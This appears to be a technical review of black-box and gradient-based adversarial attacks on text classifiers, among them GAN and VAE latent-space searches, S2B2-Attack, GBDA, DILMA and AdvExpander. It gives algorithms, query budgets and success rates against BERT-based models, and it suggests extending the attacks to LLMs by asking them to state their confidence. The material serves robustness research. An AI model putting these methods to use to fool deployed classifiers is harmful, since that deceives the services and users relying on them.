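For text, Zhao and colleagues attacked classifiers that predict entailment. They used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, and trained their generative model on its sentences of up to ten words. In each pair, the attack kept the first sentence, the premise, and changed the second, the hypothesis.

The simplest of the three target classifiers averages a sentence's word vectors. The second is an LSTM, and the third is a TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure. The coarse-to-fine search gave these results on 1,260 test sentences.

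| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average distance to the adversary | Sentences on which this classifier's adversary was farthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes. This result comes from only three classifiers, but the same pattern appeared across 80 classifiers of handwritten digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using the size of the change to compare classifiers when there is no labelled data to test them on.

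The attack uses many queries. With 100 points per shell, the simpler search would need about 1,200 queries to reach a distance of 0.12 and 2,600 to reach 0.26. Even a quarter of those numbers is more than the 166 queries that TextFooler averaged on short film reviews. An attacker could reduce the number by not sending the same sentence twice, since neighbouring points often decode to the same words.

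The experiment has no success rate because a search that keeps widening until the label changes will nearly always succeed, given enough queries. We would learn nothing about the classifier from a rate close to 100%, but the distance at which the search succeeded does differ between classifiers. A meaningful success rate requires a limit, such as a maximum distance or number of queries, so that some attempts can fail.

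This makes the results hard to compare with those of other attacks. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports success rates of 97% on sentiment and 70% on entailment, but an average distance of 0.26 can't be converted into a success rate. Moraffah and Liu later measured success rates well below 100% for the GAN attack on news and reviews, so the version they ran must stop without success on some inputs.

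### Nearby points, different meanings

One of the SNLI pairs has the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog". The correct label is contradiction, and all three classifiers predicted it until the attack changed the hypothesis.

| Classifier | New hypothesis | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | The man is walking by the dog. | Entailment |
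| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | Entailment |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | Neutral |

"A man is winning a race" still contradicts the premise if both sentences describe the same man, because he can't win a race while he is grilling. The TreeLSTM has therefore made a mistake. The attack has preserved the label but not the meaning, since the new sentence mentions neither a walk nor a dog. Only the LSTM's version comes close to a paraphrase, though it is less specific about who is walking whose dog.

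Another example shows that a changed prediction can be correct. The premise is "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct label is neutral. The attack on the TreeLSTM changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the prediction changed to contradiction, which is probably right. The word-average classifier wrongly predicted contradiction for the original hypothesis, then correctly predicted neutral when the attack changed it to "The man is lost at the woods". Both cases count as adversarial because the definition requires only that the prediction change. Even a perfect classifier would have "adversaries" under this definition, since a search that goes far enough will reach sentences that belong to another class.

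Zhao and colleagues also list sentences they generated near an original without attacking any classifier. For "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", these include a man playing an acoustic guitar, a man playing an accordion and a man playing "with an elephant". The generated sentences keep the grammatical pattern and usually the general topic, but they change the facts. Those changes may be acceptable when the label depends on the general topic, but entailment often depends on the details that change.

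In a small pilot study, people judged the adversarial hypotheses for 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question.

| Share of answers that called the adversary | Attacks on the LSTM | Attacks on the TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| grammatical | 86% | 78% |
| similar to the original | 81% | 58% |

The attack had to search farther from the originals to fool the better classifier, and the sentences it found were less similar to them and somewhat less grammatical. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairs, but the direction is what one would expect. This is a bad sign for the method, because classifiers have become much more accurate since 2017. Sentences can also be similar without having the same meaning, so probably even fewer preserved the meaning.

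### Why latent distance is a poor guide to meaning

Ribeiro and colleagues criticized Zhao and colleagues in particular, objecting that nearby sentences in latent space need not be equivalent. They added that it is hard to train a GAN to write good text.

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) give a theoretical reason for the objection in *Educating Text Autoencoders*. They studied adversarial autoencoders, close relatives of the model in the attack, which learn to rebuild sentences while keeping their latent vectors in a given distribution. Suppose the training data are two sentences about dogs and two about guitars, and the latent space has four points in two close pairs. The encoder could put the dog sentences next to each other or put each one next to a guitar sentence. Shen and colleagues prove that, if the networks are flexible enough, the best achievable reconstruction score is the same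 either way, so training does not favor putting similar sentences together.

Real networks aren't perfectly flexible, and the guitar examples show that their latent spaces have some order. To measure how much, Shen and colleagues took sentences from Yelp reviews and, for each one, found the ten others that needed the fewest word edits to match it. They then checked how many of those ten were also among the sentence's nearest neighbours in latent space. For the autoencoder used in the GAN attack, the share was below 1%, the lowest of the five models they tested.

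That result doesn't measure the attack's own errors, because Shen and colleagues used reviews instead of SNLI, and the encoder's codes instead of the inverter's latent vectors. They also measured shared words, not shared meaning. But if even similarly worded sentences don't get nearby codes, a small latent distance is weak evidence that two sentences mean the same thing.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. In their model, sentences a few word edits apart had codes with high cosine similarity, higher than in a plain autoencoder. Both findings can be true if unrelated sentences also have similar codes, because a sentence can then be close to its rewordings but even closer to many unrelated sentences.

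Shen and colleagues propose deleting random words from each training sentence and training the model to restore the original. Sentences that share many words can turn into each other through such deletions, so the model does best by placing them close together. In their tests, this method found 1.5 to 2 times as many of the true neighbours as a standard adversarial autoencoder. The drawback for an attacker is that one of the deleted words may be "not", so the training would also pull together sentences with opposite meanings.

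Zhao and colleagues assume that a generated sentence stays in the original's class if the change is small enough, and they acknowledge that large changes sometimes produced examples that seemed to belong to another class. They argue that this happens with classifiers that need much larger changes before they can be fooled, so the distance still separates strong classifiers from weak ones. This is a reasonable defence of using the distance to rank classifiers, but it doesn't help someone who needs every adversarial sentence to be a real error, because they give no distance below which the class, let alone the meaning, is sure to stay the same.

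Setting a maximum distance would exclude the worst cases, but the limit would be hard to choose. "The man is walking by the dog" already describes a different event, even though it came from the classifier with the shortest average distance. The attacker would still need people or a separate measure of meaning to check each sentence.

### Later generators and a return to latent space in images

Zhao and colleagues expected that other generative models, such as VAEs, could replace the GAN. Moraffah and Liu later used a VAE for text. In their view, GANs are unstable, so a slight change to a latent vector can abruptly change the meaning. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, would be another option, but *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes its use against text classifiers as almost unexplored.

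The GAN attack is still available in OpenAttack, with two generators to choose from. One was trained on SNLI and the other on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. A researcher who uses the attack on news stories is therefore searching a space built from a different kind of text, so poor results could come from this mismatch as well as from searching a latent space.

Researchers are still studying latent-space search for images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of the VAE inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It uses the gradients of a surrogate classifier to find a latent vector whose decoded image the surrogate misclassifies, then tries that image on other classifiers. With one common network as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine classifiers, including the surrogate, compared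 with 83.4% for the best of seven earlier attacks.

Shaar and colleagues keep the image similar by decoding each candidate, comparing it with the original pixel by pixel, and penalising any change larger than 16/255 of the full range. They don't rely on latent distance because, they explain, a limit on the latent vector has no principled connection to a limit on the pixels. It has no principled connection to a limit on changes in a sentence's meaning either, but an attacker on text has no pixels to compare after decoding.

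## Learning a distribution of adversarial sentences with a variational autoencoder

The GAN attack searches outwards in every direction because its only feedback is whether the label has changed. With class probabilities, an attacker could also see which directions bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Moraffah and Liu designed S2B2-Attack (score-based sentence-level black-box attack) to use the probabilities this way.

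### Moving a distribution instead of ranking sentences

Suppose a paraphrasing program writes three versions of a positive review, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 of being positive. The third is the closest to being misclassified, but the sentences have no defined relationship to one another, so there is no way to use the probabilities to construct a fourth that would score lower. For this reason, Moraffah and Liu say that probabilities can only rank separate paraphrases or GAN samples.

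S2B2-Attack instead draws its candidates from a probability distribution whose mean is a list of numbers. The attacker uses the classifier's replies to a batch of samples to determine whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the average loss, then moves the mean accordingly.

A distribution also gives the attacker a smoother loss to optimize than a single point does. A small step in latent space often leaves the decoded sentence unchanged, and a slightly longer one replaces a word, so the loss at a single point stays flat and then jumps. The average loss over many random points changes gradually as the distribution moves. In one dimension, suppose that every point above 1 decodes to a sentence that fools the classifier, and that the samples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the samples land above 1 when the mean is 0, and about 31% do when it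 is 0.5, so the attacker can tell that increasing the mean helps.

Li, Li and colleagues (*NATTACK*, 2019) had already made this argument for images, where some defended classifiers respond too erratically for an attacker to estimate their gradients reliably. Their attack also uses the margin loss to fit the mean of a normal distribution. S2B2-Attack applies nearly the same method to the latent space of a text generator.

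Probabilities can also guide the search for new sentences, so the claim that they can only rank separate ones is too strong. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm that starts with 60 altered versions of a text, each with up to five changed words. It favours versions with a smaller gap between the two class scores when choosing parents for the next generation, so the scores influence which new texts appear. A language model that receives earlier scores in its prompt uses them in a similar way. The GAN's latent vectors are also lists of numbers, so an attacker could fit a distribution over them by the same method, although Moraffah and Liu call the GAN's search space discrete. S2B2-Attack adds a mathematical rule for turning the scores into a search direction.

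### What a variational autoencoder learns

The autoencoder in the GAN attack maps each sentence to a single latent vector. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder instead outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector. During training, the model draws a random vector from this distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from it. Since the draws vary, the decoder must learn to produce the right sentence from a region of the latent space.

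Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latent vectors z for the sentence x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to x when it starts from z. The prior, p(z), is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The ELBO is called a lower bound because it never exceeds the logarithm of the probability that the whole model gives to x.

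The reconstruction term, before the minus sign, rewards the decoder for rebuilding the sentence. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a single latent number with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$$

The KL term is 0.17 for a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, but 6.31 for a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It therefore penalizes encodings that place sentences in tiny regions far apart. Without it, training could shrink the standard deviations until the draws hardly varied, and the model would again be close to an ordinary autoencoder.

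Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give evidence that this matters for text in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, where they compressed chunks of four tokens into vectors. When they trained only for reconstruction, a minor change to a vector could produce unrelated text. They added a KL term and randomly dropped some tokens and latent values during training. The new decoder recovered more than 99.9% of tokens despite noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The decoder in S2B2-Attack has a harder task, since the attack encodes whole texts and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.

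### OPTIMUS

Moraffah and Liu use OPTIMUS, a VAE that Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) built from two existing language models, BERT and GPT-2. BERT, the encoder, summarises the sentence in one vector, which a further layer compresses into the latent vector. GPT-2, the decoder, writes the new sentence token by token. It receives the latent vector both as an extra memory that every layer can use and as an addition to every token's vector.

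GPT-2 can write plausible sentences without any latent vector, which makes such a model hard to train. The easiest way to reduce the KL term is to give every sentence the same distribution, the prior, but then the latent vector carries no information. To prevent this, Li, Gao and colleagues train in ten cycles. The KL term is off for half of each cycle, then rises gradually for a quarter and stays at full strength for the last quarter. They also stop penalising any latent dimension whose KL term is already below a set minimum. In their tests, 32 latent dimensions remained in use, whereas most earlier text VAEs in the comparison used fewer than 20.

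OPTIMUS was first trained on about two million Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens. Moraffah and Liu then trained it for one pass through the target classifier's training set, so that its output would read like the news stories or reviews they wanted to attack.

Sentences decoded from points on a straight line between two latent vectors show how the space is organised. In one example from Li, Gao and colleagues, the line runs from "children are looking for the water to be clear" to "there are two people playing soccer", passing through "children are looking at the water" and "the people are watching a group of ducks". Neighbouring sentences are fluent and often share a pattern, so the space is reasonably smooth. But "looking for the water" and "looking at the water" differ in meaning even though they are only a tenth of the line apart.

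Moraffah and Liu note that any text VAE could replace OPTIMUS. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) lists newer ones such as Della, AdaVAE and LlamaVAE, though the survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) still uses OPTIMUS as its representative example.

### The attack step by step

The attack leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged and adjusts only μ, the mean of the noise.

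1. Encode the original sentence x to get its latent vector, z_orig.
2. Draw 20 noise vectors δ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² = 1.
3. Add each noise vector to z_orig and decode the results into 20 sentences.
4. Send the sentences to the classifier, and compute each one's loss from the class probabilities and its similarity to the original.
5. Use the 20 losses to estimate how the average loss changes with μ, and move μ a small step in the direction that lowers it.
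6. Repeat for up to 50 rounds, then draw adversarial sentences from the final distribution.

With 20 sentences in each of 50 rounds, the attack uses at most 1,000 queries, plus any needed to check the final draws. Moraffah and Liu compare this with TextFooler, which averages a similar number on long film reviews. The comparison is fair for texts of that length, but TextFooler needs far fewer queries on short ones. They also argue that defences that count queries won't detect their attack, because such defences don't detect word-level attacks with similar query budgets. They did not test this, and a defence could also look for batches of similar texts.

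The query budget is small for this kind of search. For images, Li, Li and colleagues used 300 samples per round for up to 600 rounds, or as many as 180,000 queries. With only 20 samples per round, each estimate of the direction is much noisier.

### Where the direction comes from

The method for estimating the direction is natural evolution strategies (NES), described by Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*. Write ℓ(δ) for the loss of the sentence that noise δ produces, and π(δ|μ) for the probability density of that noise when its mean is μ. The attack tries to minimise the average loss:

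$$J(\mu) = \int \ell(\delta)\,\pi(\delta|\mu)\,d\delta$$

Only π depends on μ. The loss of a given noise vector stays the same wherever the mean is, so the gradient applies to π alone:

$$\nabla_\mu J = \int \ell(\delta)\,\nabla_\mu \pi(\delta|\mu)\,d\delta$$

This isn't yet an average that an attacker can estimate from samples, because π no longer appears as a weight. The derivative of a logarithm fixes that. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇ log π, and substituting this gives

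$$\nabla_\mu J = \int \ell(\delta)\,\nabla_\mu \log \pi(\delta|\mu)\,\pi(\delta|\mu)\,d\delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\delta)\,\nabla_\mu \log \pi(\delta|\mu)]$$

For a normal distribution with the same variance in every dimension,

$$\log \pi(\delta|\mu) = \text{constant} - \frac{\lVert \delta - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \nabla_\mu \log \pi(\delta|\mu) = \frac{\delta - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

With p samples, the estimated gradient and the update are therefore

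$$g = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \ell(\delta_i)\,\frac{\delta_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\, g$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The classifier and the decoder enter the formula only through the losses, so the attacker doesn't need the gradients of either. Moraffah and Liu write the formula with the probability of the decoded sentence in place of π. But μ affects the sentence only through the noise, so the calculation comes down to the normal distribution above.

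The word "natural" refers to a correction that this attack doesn't need. Wierstra and colleagues show that the plain gradient is unstable when σ is small, because dividing by σ² makes the steps very large. The natural gradient corrects this by multiplying by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when its parameters do. *Mirror Natural Evolution Strategies* (2019) gives the Fisher matrix for a normal distribution. For the mean, it is 1/σ² in each dimension, so multiplying by the inverse cancels the division and leaves ℓ(δ)(δ − μ). Moraffah and Liu fix σ² at 1, so the plain and natural gradients are the same.

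### One update by hand

In an invented example with a one-dimensional latent space, μ starts at 0, σ² is 1, and the attacker draws three samples near "The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight". The loss is the margin loss without the similarity penalty.

| Noise δ | Decoded sentence | Probability of positive | Loss | Loss × (δ − μ)/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | The story is thin, but the cast is a delight | 0.92 | 2.44 | −1.95 |
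| 0.2 | The plot is thin, though the cast is a delight | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | The plot is thin, and the cast is a pleasure | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

The last column averages −0.15. With Moraffah and Liu's learning rate of 0.01, the new mean is 0 − 0.01 × (−0.15) = 0.0015. Each sample pushes the mean away from itself in proportion to its loss. The sample at −0.8 pushes hardest, so the mean moves right, towards the sentence that came closest to fooling the classifier.

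The step is tiny compared with the noise, whose standard deviation is 1. Fifty steps of this size would move the mean by less than 0.08. Moving it by a full standard deviation in 50 rounds would require a gradient that averages 2 in a constant direction. That is possible against a very confident classifier, since a probability of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9. With smaller gradients, though, the last round would sample from almost the same distribution as the first, and much of the attack's success could come from trying up to 1,000 random sentences near the original rather than from learning a better distribution.

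To make better use of a few samples, Li, Li and colleagues subtract the batch's average loss from each loss before each update, then divide by the standard deviation of the batch's losses. In the example, subtracting the average of 1.81 leaves losses of 0.63, 0.18 and −0.82, and the gradient becomes −0.46, three times as large. The best sample now moves the mean towards itself, whereas before it moved the mean away, only less than the other samples did. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the direction that an infinite number of samples would give, but it removes much of the noise from a small batch. Moraffah and Liu's description of S2B2-Attack doesn't include this step.

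### The penalty for losing the meaning

Nothing in the margin loss keeps the mean close to zero, or the sentence close to the original. Moraffah and Liu therefore add a penalty:

$$L'(x^*) = L(x^*) + \lambda\,\big(1 - R(x, x^*)\big)$$

Here R is the weighted BERTScore recall, and λ sets how much similarity matters compared with fooling the classifier. The attacker computes R without querying the classifier.

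Suppose candidate A has a margin loss of 0.41 and a recall of 0.95. Candidate B already fools the classifier, so its margin loss is 0, but its recall is only 0.50. With λ = 1, their total losses are 0.46 and 0.50, so A is slightly better. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.44 and 0.25, so B is clearly better. Moraffah and Liu chose λ from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and found that higher values gave more similar sentences but fewer successful attacks.

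Once most samples fool the classifier, only the penalty distinguishes them, so the updates move the mean towards sentences that resemble the original. This is an advantage over a search that stops at its first success.

However, the penalty depends on how well BERTScore captures meaning, and the pair of opposite sentences that Sultana and colleagues compared had a BERTScore of 0.96. At that level of recall, a reversal of meaning would add only 0.04 to the loss with λ = 1, which even a small drop in the classifier's confidence could outweigh. Recall also ignores anything extra in the new sentence, so an attack can add a new claim with little or no increase in the penalty as long as the old words remain. Because the penalty is only part of the loss, a sentence with low similarity can still count as a success unless the attacker adds a minimum score.

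### What "variational" refers to

Li, Gao and colleagues trained the OPTIMUS VAE with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to approximate one that is too hard to compute. Moraffah and Liu's attack does not itself use variational inference. It has no ELBO or KL term, and it fits only the mean μ while keeping the variance fixed. If the latent vector had 32 dimensions, μ would be 32 numbers.

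The adversarial distribution is the distribution of sentences the decoder produces from samples of this normal distribution. It can have a complicated shape, because the decoder may map one region of latent space to a single sentence and a neighbouring region to hundreds. It is also specific to one input. The mean that works for one review gives no adversarial sentences for the next, so the attacker has to start again with each text.

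### Whether the decoder returns the original

The attack assumes that decoding z_orig without noise returns the original sentence or one very close to it, but this isn't guaranteed. If the decoder returns a different sentence, the search starts from the wrong place, as it does in the GAN attack when the inverter makes an error.

The results for OPTIMUS suggest that this is a serious problem for reviews. In the configuration that Li, Gao and colleagues considered a good compromise, Yelp reviews had a KL cost of 15.1 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) and a reconstruction error of 329.0 nats. The latent vector therefore supplies at most about 4% of the information needed to specify a review, and GPT-2 fills in the rest with what is typical of reviews. For the short sentences in SNLI, the figures were 16.4 and 22.1 nats, so the vector supplies up to about 42%. Li, Gao and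 colleagues acknowledge that such a compact vector has difficulty representing long or complex sentences.

The adversarial examples that Moraffah and Liu publish are much more faithful to the original text than these figures suggest. One news story about a hairdresser in Japan still names Tetsuo Ishihara and the Gion geisha district after the attack. A vector that carries 15 nats has little room for such details. Moraffah and Liu don't report the size of their latent vector, the strength of their KL term or how often decoding without noise returned the input, so it is hard to tell how their version of OPTIMUS kept these details.

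Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, show that a weaker autoencoder can replace a story with a different one before any attack begins. They combined BERT with an LSTM decoder and trained it on AG News, one of the datasets Moraffah and Liu use. The autoencoder turned a story about American cyclists winning three Olympic medals into one about Australian cricketers in India, and a story about sanctions on rebels in Burundi into a report of a shooting in Gaza. The first was still sport and the second was still world news.

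An attacker can check for this by decoding z_orig without noise, comparing the reconstruction with the original, and querying the classifier once with the reconstruction. If the classifier already labels it differently from the original, the autoencoder, not the search, caused the apparent success.

Even when a VAE reconstructs a sentence accurately, nearby latent vectors can decode to sentences with very different meanings. Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for places where a tiny step in latent space causes an unusually large change in the output. They tested five VAEs built from LSTMs. They found over 200 such places in a cube about 0.1 wide, in a space more than 5 wide. In one case, neighbouring vectors decoded to "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". OPTIMUS is a stronger model and may have fewer of these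 jumps. NES can work despite them because it averages over samples, but the average loss doesn't show whether an individual sentence has kept its meaning.

The direction of a change to a latent vector can matter more than its size. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) reports that, in a more recent text autoencoder, changes to the vectors that followed the errors of a fast text generator raised the decoder's error by 6.07, while random changes at the same setting raised it by 0.13. If OPTIMUS behaves similarly, many of the 20 random samples in a round could decode to almost the same sentence, and a small but consistent shift in the mean could abruptly change the decoded sentence.

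### Data, targets and cost

S2B2-Attack is a black-box attack, but Moraffah and Liu acknowledge that it needs the classifier's training data to fine-tune OPTIMUS. The owner of a commercial service would rarely share that data. An outsider could collect similar reviews or news stories instead, though the decoder's sentences might then be less like the classifier's usual input.

The three target models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, were discriminative classifiers, which return a probability for each class. Moraffah and Liu say that the attack doesn't work on generative models such as GPT and T5, which write their answer as text. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) suggests a workaround, which is to ask the language model to state its confidence along with its answer. Its attack uses that number to decide whether to keep a change to the input, and the same number could replace the class probability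 in Moraffah and Liu's loss. But NES needs the loss to differ between samples, so if a model reports 90% confidence for all 20 sentences, NES has no direction for its next update.

Training a classifier on the attack's output would take a lot of computation. Li, Li and colleagues expected learned distributions to make such training faster, since drawing another sample takes little computation once the distribution exists. Moraffah and Liu list the computation required as a limitation because training would need new samples at every iteration. Both can be right, because fitting the distribution takes most of the computation. AG News has 120,000 training texts, so fitting one distribution to each could take 120 million queries. The distributions would also become outdated as the classifier learned to resist them.

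In August 2025, Arizona State University's technology-licensing office began advertising the attack, with Moraffah and Liu listed as its inventors. The office proposes using it to test the security of online text classifiers and cites the 2024 paper as evidence. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

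## Learning word distributions and generators that attack

S2B2-Attack uses the target's scores to move a normal distribution through a VAE's latent space, so the decoder has to generate every sentence it tries. An attacker can instead learn a probability for each word at each position in the sentence, which needs no decoder, or train a text generator once and use it to attack any number of inputs. Both approaches usually require much more access to a classifier during training than during the attack, and some of these methods are black-box only after training.

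### A probability for every word at every position

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). For a text of n tokens, GBDA keeps a matrix of scores Θ, with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns row i into probabilities, and the attack draws a token for each position independently:

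$$\pi_i = \text{softmax}(\Theta_i), \qquad z_i \sim \pi_i$$

At the start, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15, and all others have 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 76% or 98%. The attack has to change the scores until most samples fool the classifier.

Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA therefore replaces the choice with a blend, called the Gumbel-softmax:

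$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T)}$$

Here g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature T sets how evenly the words are blended. Suppose the last word of "the cast is a delight" can only be "delight", with a score of 2, or "asset", with a score of 0. If the noise is −0.3 for "delight" and 1.1 for "asset", the totals are 1.7 and 1.1. At a temperature of 1, the blend is 65% "delight" and 35% "asset". At 0.1, it is 99.8% "delight". The classifier receives the average of the two words' vectors, weighted by these proportions. No word has that average as its vector, but the loss now changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can use its gradient to adjust them.

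The full objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{lm}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{sim}\,(1 - R(x, \tilde{\pi}))\big]$$

The first term, ℓ, is the margin loss with a constant κ of 3, 5 or 10 added before negative values are set to zero. With κ = 3, the loss reaches zero only when the classifier assigns a wrong class about 20 times the probability of the true one. NLL is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model, which penalises clumsy wording, and R is the weighted BERTScore recall that S2B2-Attack later used. GBDA runs 100 gradient steps with ten samples each, which takes about 20 seconds per text.

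The fluency term matters because GBDA draws each token independently. Suppose "asset" fools the classifier and "delight" doesn't. The attack then has to change two words, because "a delight" must become "an asset".

| Stage | Probability of "an" | Probability of "asset" | Samples with "a delight" | Samples with "an asset" | Samples with "a asset" or "an delight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 12% | 78% | 1% | 21% |
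| After lowering only the classifier loss | 12% | 95% | 4% | 11% | 84% |
| After adding the fluency term | 95% | 95% | 0% | 91% | 9% |

The classifier loss raises the probability of "asset" but gives no reason to change the article. The language model assigns a low probability to "a asset", so its term raises the probability of "an". Mismatches between article and noun become rare only when both probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the distribution concentrates on a few very similar sentences.

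### Transfer from a surrogate to the target

For a black-box version of the attack, Guo and colleagues fitted each matrix with gradients from a surrogate, a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. They then drew up to 1,000 sentences from the matrix and sent them to a BERT classifier until the predicted label changed. They used BERT's output only to decide when to stop, so the attack is decision-based.

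The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries and the USE similarity in brackets. BERT-Attack replaces words with alternatives suggested by BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | GBDA | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% (107; 0.69) | 10.6% (213; 0.63) | 12.6% (357; 0.57) |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 2.6% (43; 0.83) | 5.1% (273; 0.77) | 6.6% (743; 0.74) |
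| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 8.5% (116; 0.92) | 11.4% (454; 0.86) | 13.6% (1,134; 0.86) |

GBDA did better on all three measures, although the other two attacks also had access to BERT's probabilities. But only GBDA had a surrogate trained on the same task. The same matrices lowered three other transformer classifiers' accuracy on IMDB to 12–17%, so the surrogate's weaknesses were not unique to GPT-2. The attack might transfer less well if the attacker lacked suitable labelled data for training the surrogate.

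Transfer also lowers similarity to the original text. On AG News, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy to 2.5% with a USE similarity of 0.82 when it used BERT's own gradients, and to 8.8% with a similarity of 0.69 when it used the surrogate's. Lowering the weight on similarity made the attack transfer better.

Guo and colleagues say their examples preserve most of the original meaning, but several change the facts. In one news story, "accession talks with Turkey" became "accession talks with Barcelona". In another, the number of "personal computers" worldwide became the number of "personal consumers", and the prediction changed from science to business. An entailment example replaced "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value", which reverses the claim and may well make the classifier's new answer correct. GBDA can only replace tokens one for one, so it can't add or remove a word to repair a sentence.

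*A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) introduced DILMA, which adjusts a language model instead of a matrix. For each input, DILMA starts from the same BERT-like model and tunes the last layers until the model's samples fool an LSTM surrogate. An optional second term keeps the number of changed words small. DILMA then picks a sample using only the surrogate, so it doesn't need to query the target. Without the second term, it lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 94% to 57% on one set of film reviews and from 95% to 82% on AG News. Samples from the untuned model lowered accuracy to 72% and 89%. One of DILMA's rewrites turned "a gripping movie" with "touching" performances into "a horror movie" with "demanding" lyrics.

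### A generator that writes from scratch

GBDA and DILMA, like S2B2-Attack, have to start again with every input. A trained generator uses the same weights for all inputs. Training takes longer, but afterwards each new text needs only one pass through the network.

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a class label along with the latent vector. They first trained it as an ordinary VAE on film reviews, then added a loss that falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class. This second step used the target's gradients, so training was white-box. After training, the attacker chooses a class, draws a random latent vector and decodes it without querying the target.

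A generator trained to produce "positive" reviews that a classifier labels negative can do so most easily by producing negative reviews. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues trained a discriminator for each class, similar to a GAN's critic. They then checked 100 generated texts per setting by hand and counted a text as valid if a person would give it the intended class.

| Dataset and training | Texts that fooled the classifier | Valid texts |
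|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, with discriminators | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, without | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB, with discriminators | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB, without | 94.3% | 12% |

The success rates alone would favour training without discriminators, even though most of the resulting texts belong to the wrong class.

A text written from scratch has no original whose meaning it should preserve, so people can judge only its class. Such texts are enough for someone who wants to flood a review site or collect extra training data, but they don't help a developer test whether rewording a particular review changes the prediction. The generator can also rewrite a given review, which fooled the classifier on 87.1% of Rotten Tomatoes texts. One of its rewrites replaced "read the novel" with "love the book".

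### Inserting modifiers with AdvExpander

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines a generator trained once with a search for each input. The generator, a conditional VAE trained on a large general corpus without any classifier, generates modifiers such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people".

1. A parser finds phrases in the input that can take another modifier.
2. Trial insertions show which of these phrases affect the target's prediction most.
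3. For each chosen phrase, a small network proposes latent vectors, and the VAE decodes them into modifiers.
4. The target's probabilities serve as a reward for adjusting the small network over 80 steps, while the VAE's own weights stay fixed.
5. If any expanded text fools the target, the attack returns the most fluent one.

AdvExpander lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.7% to 27.2% on SNLI and from 92.0% to 16.4% on IMDB. Shao and colleagues put the maximum at 240 queries for SNLI (three insertions times 80 steps). The true maximum may be higher because the search keeps up to five partly expanded texts at a time.

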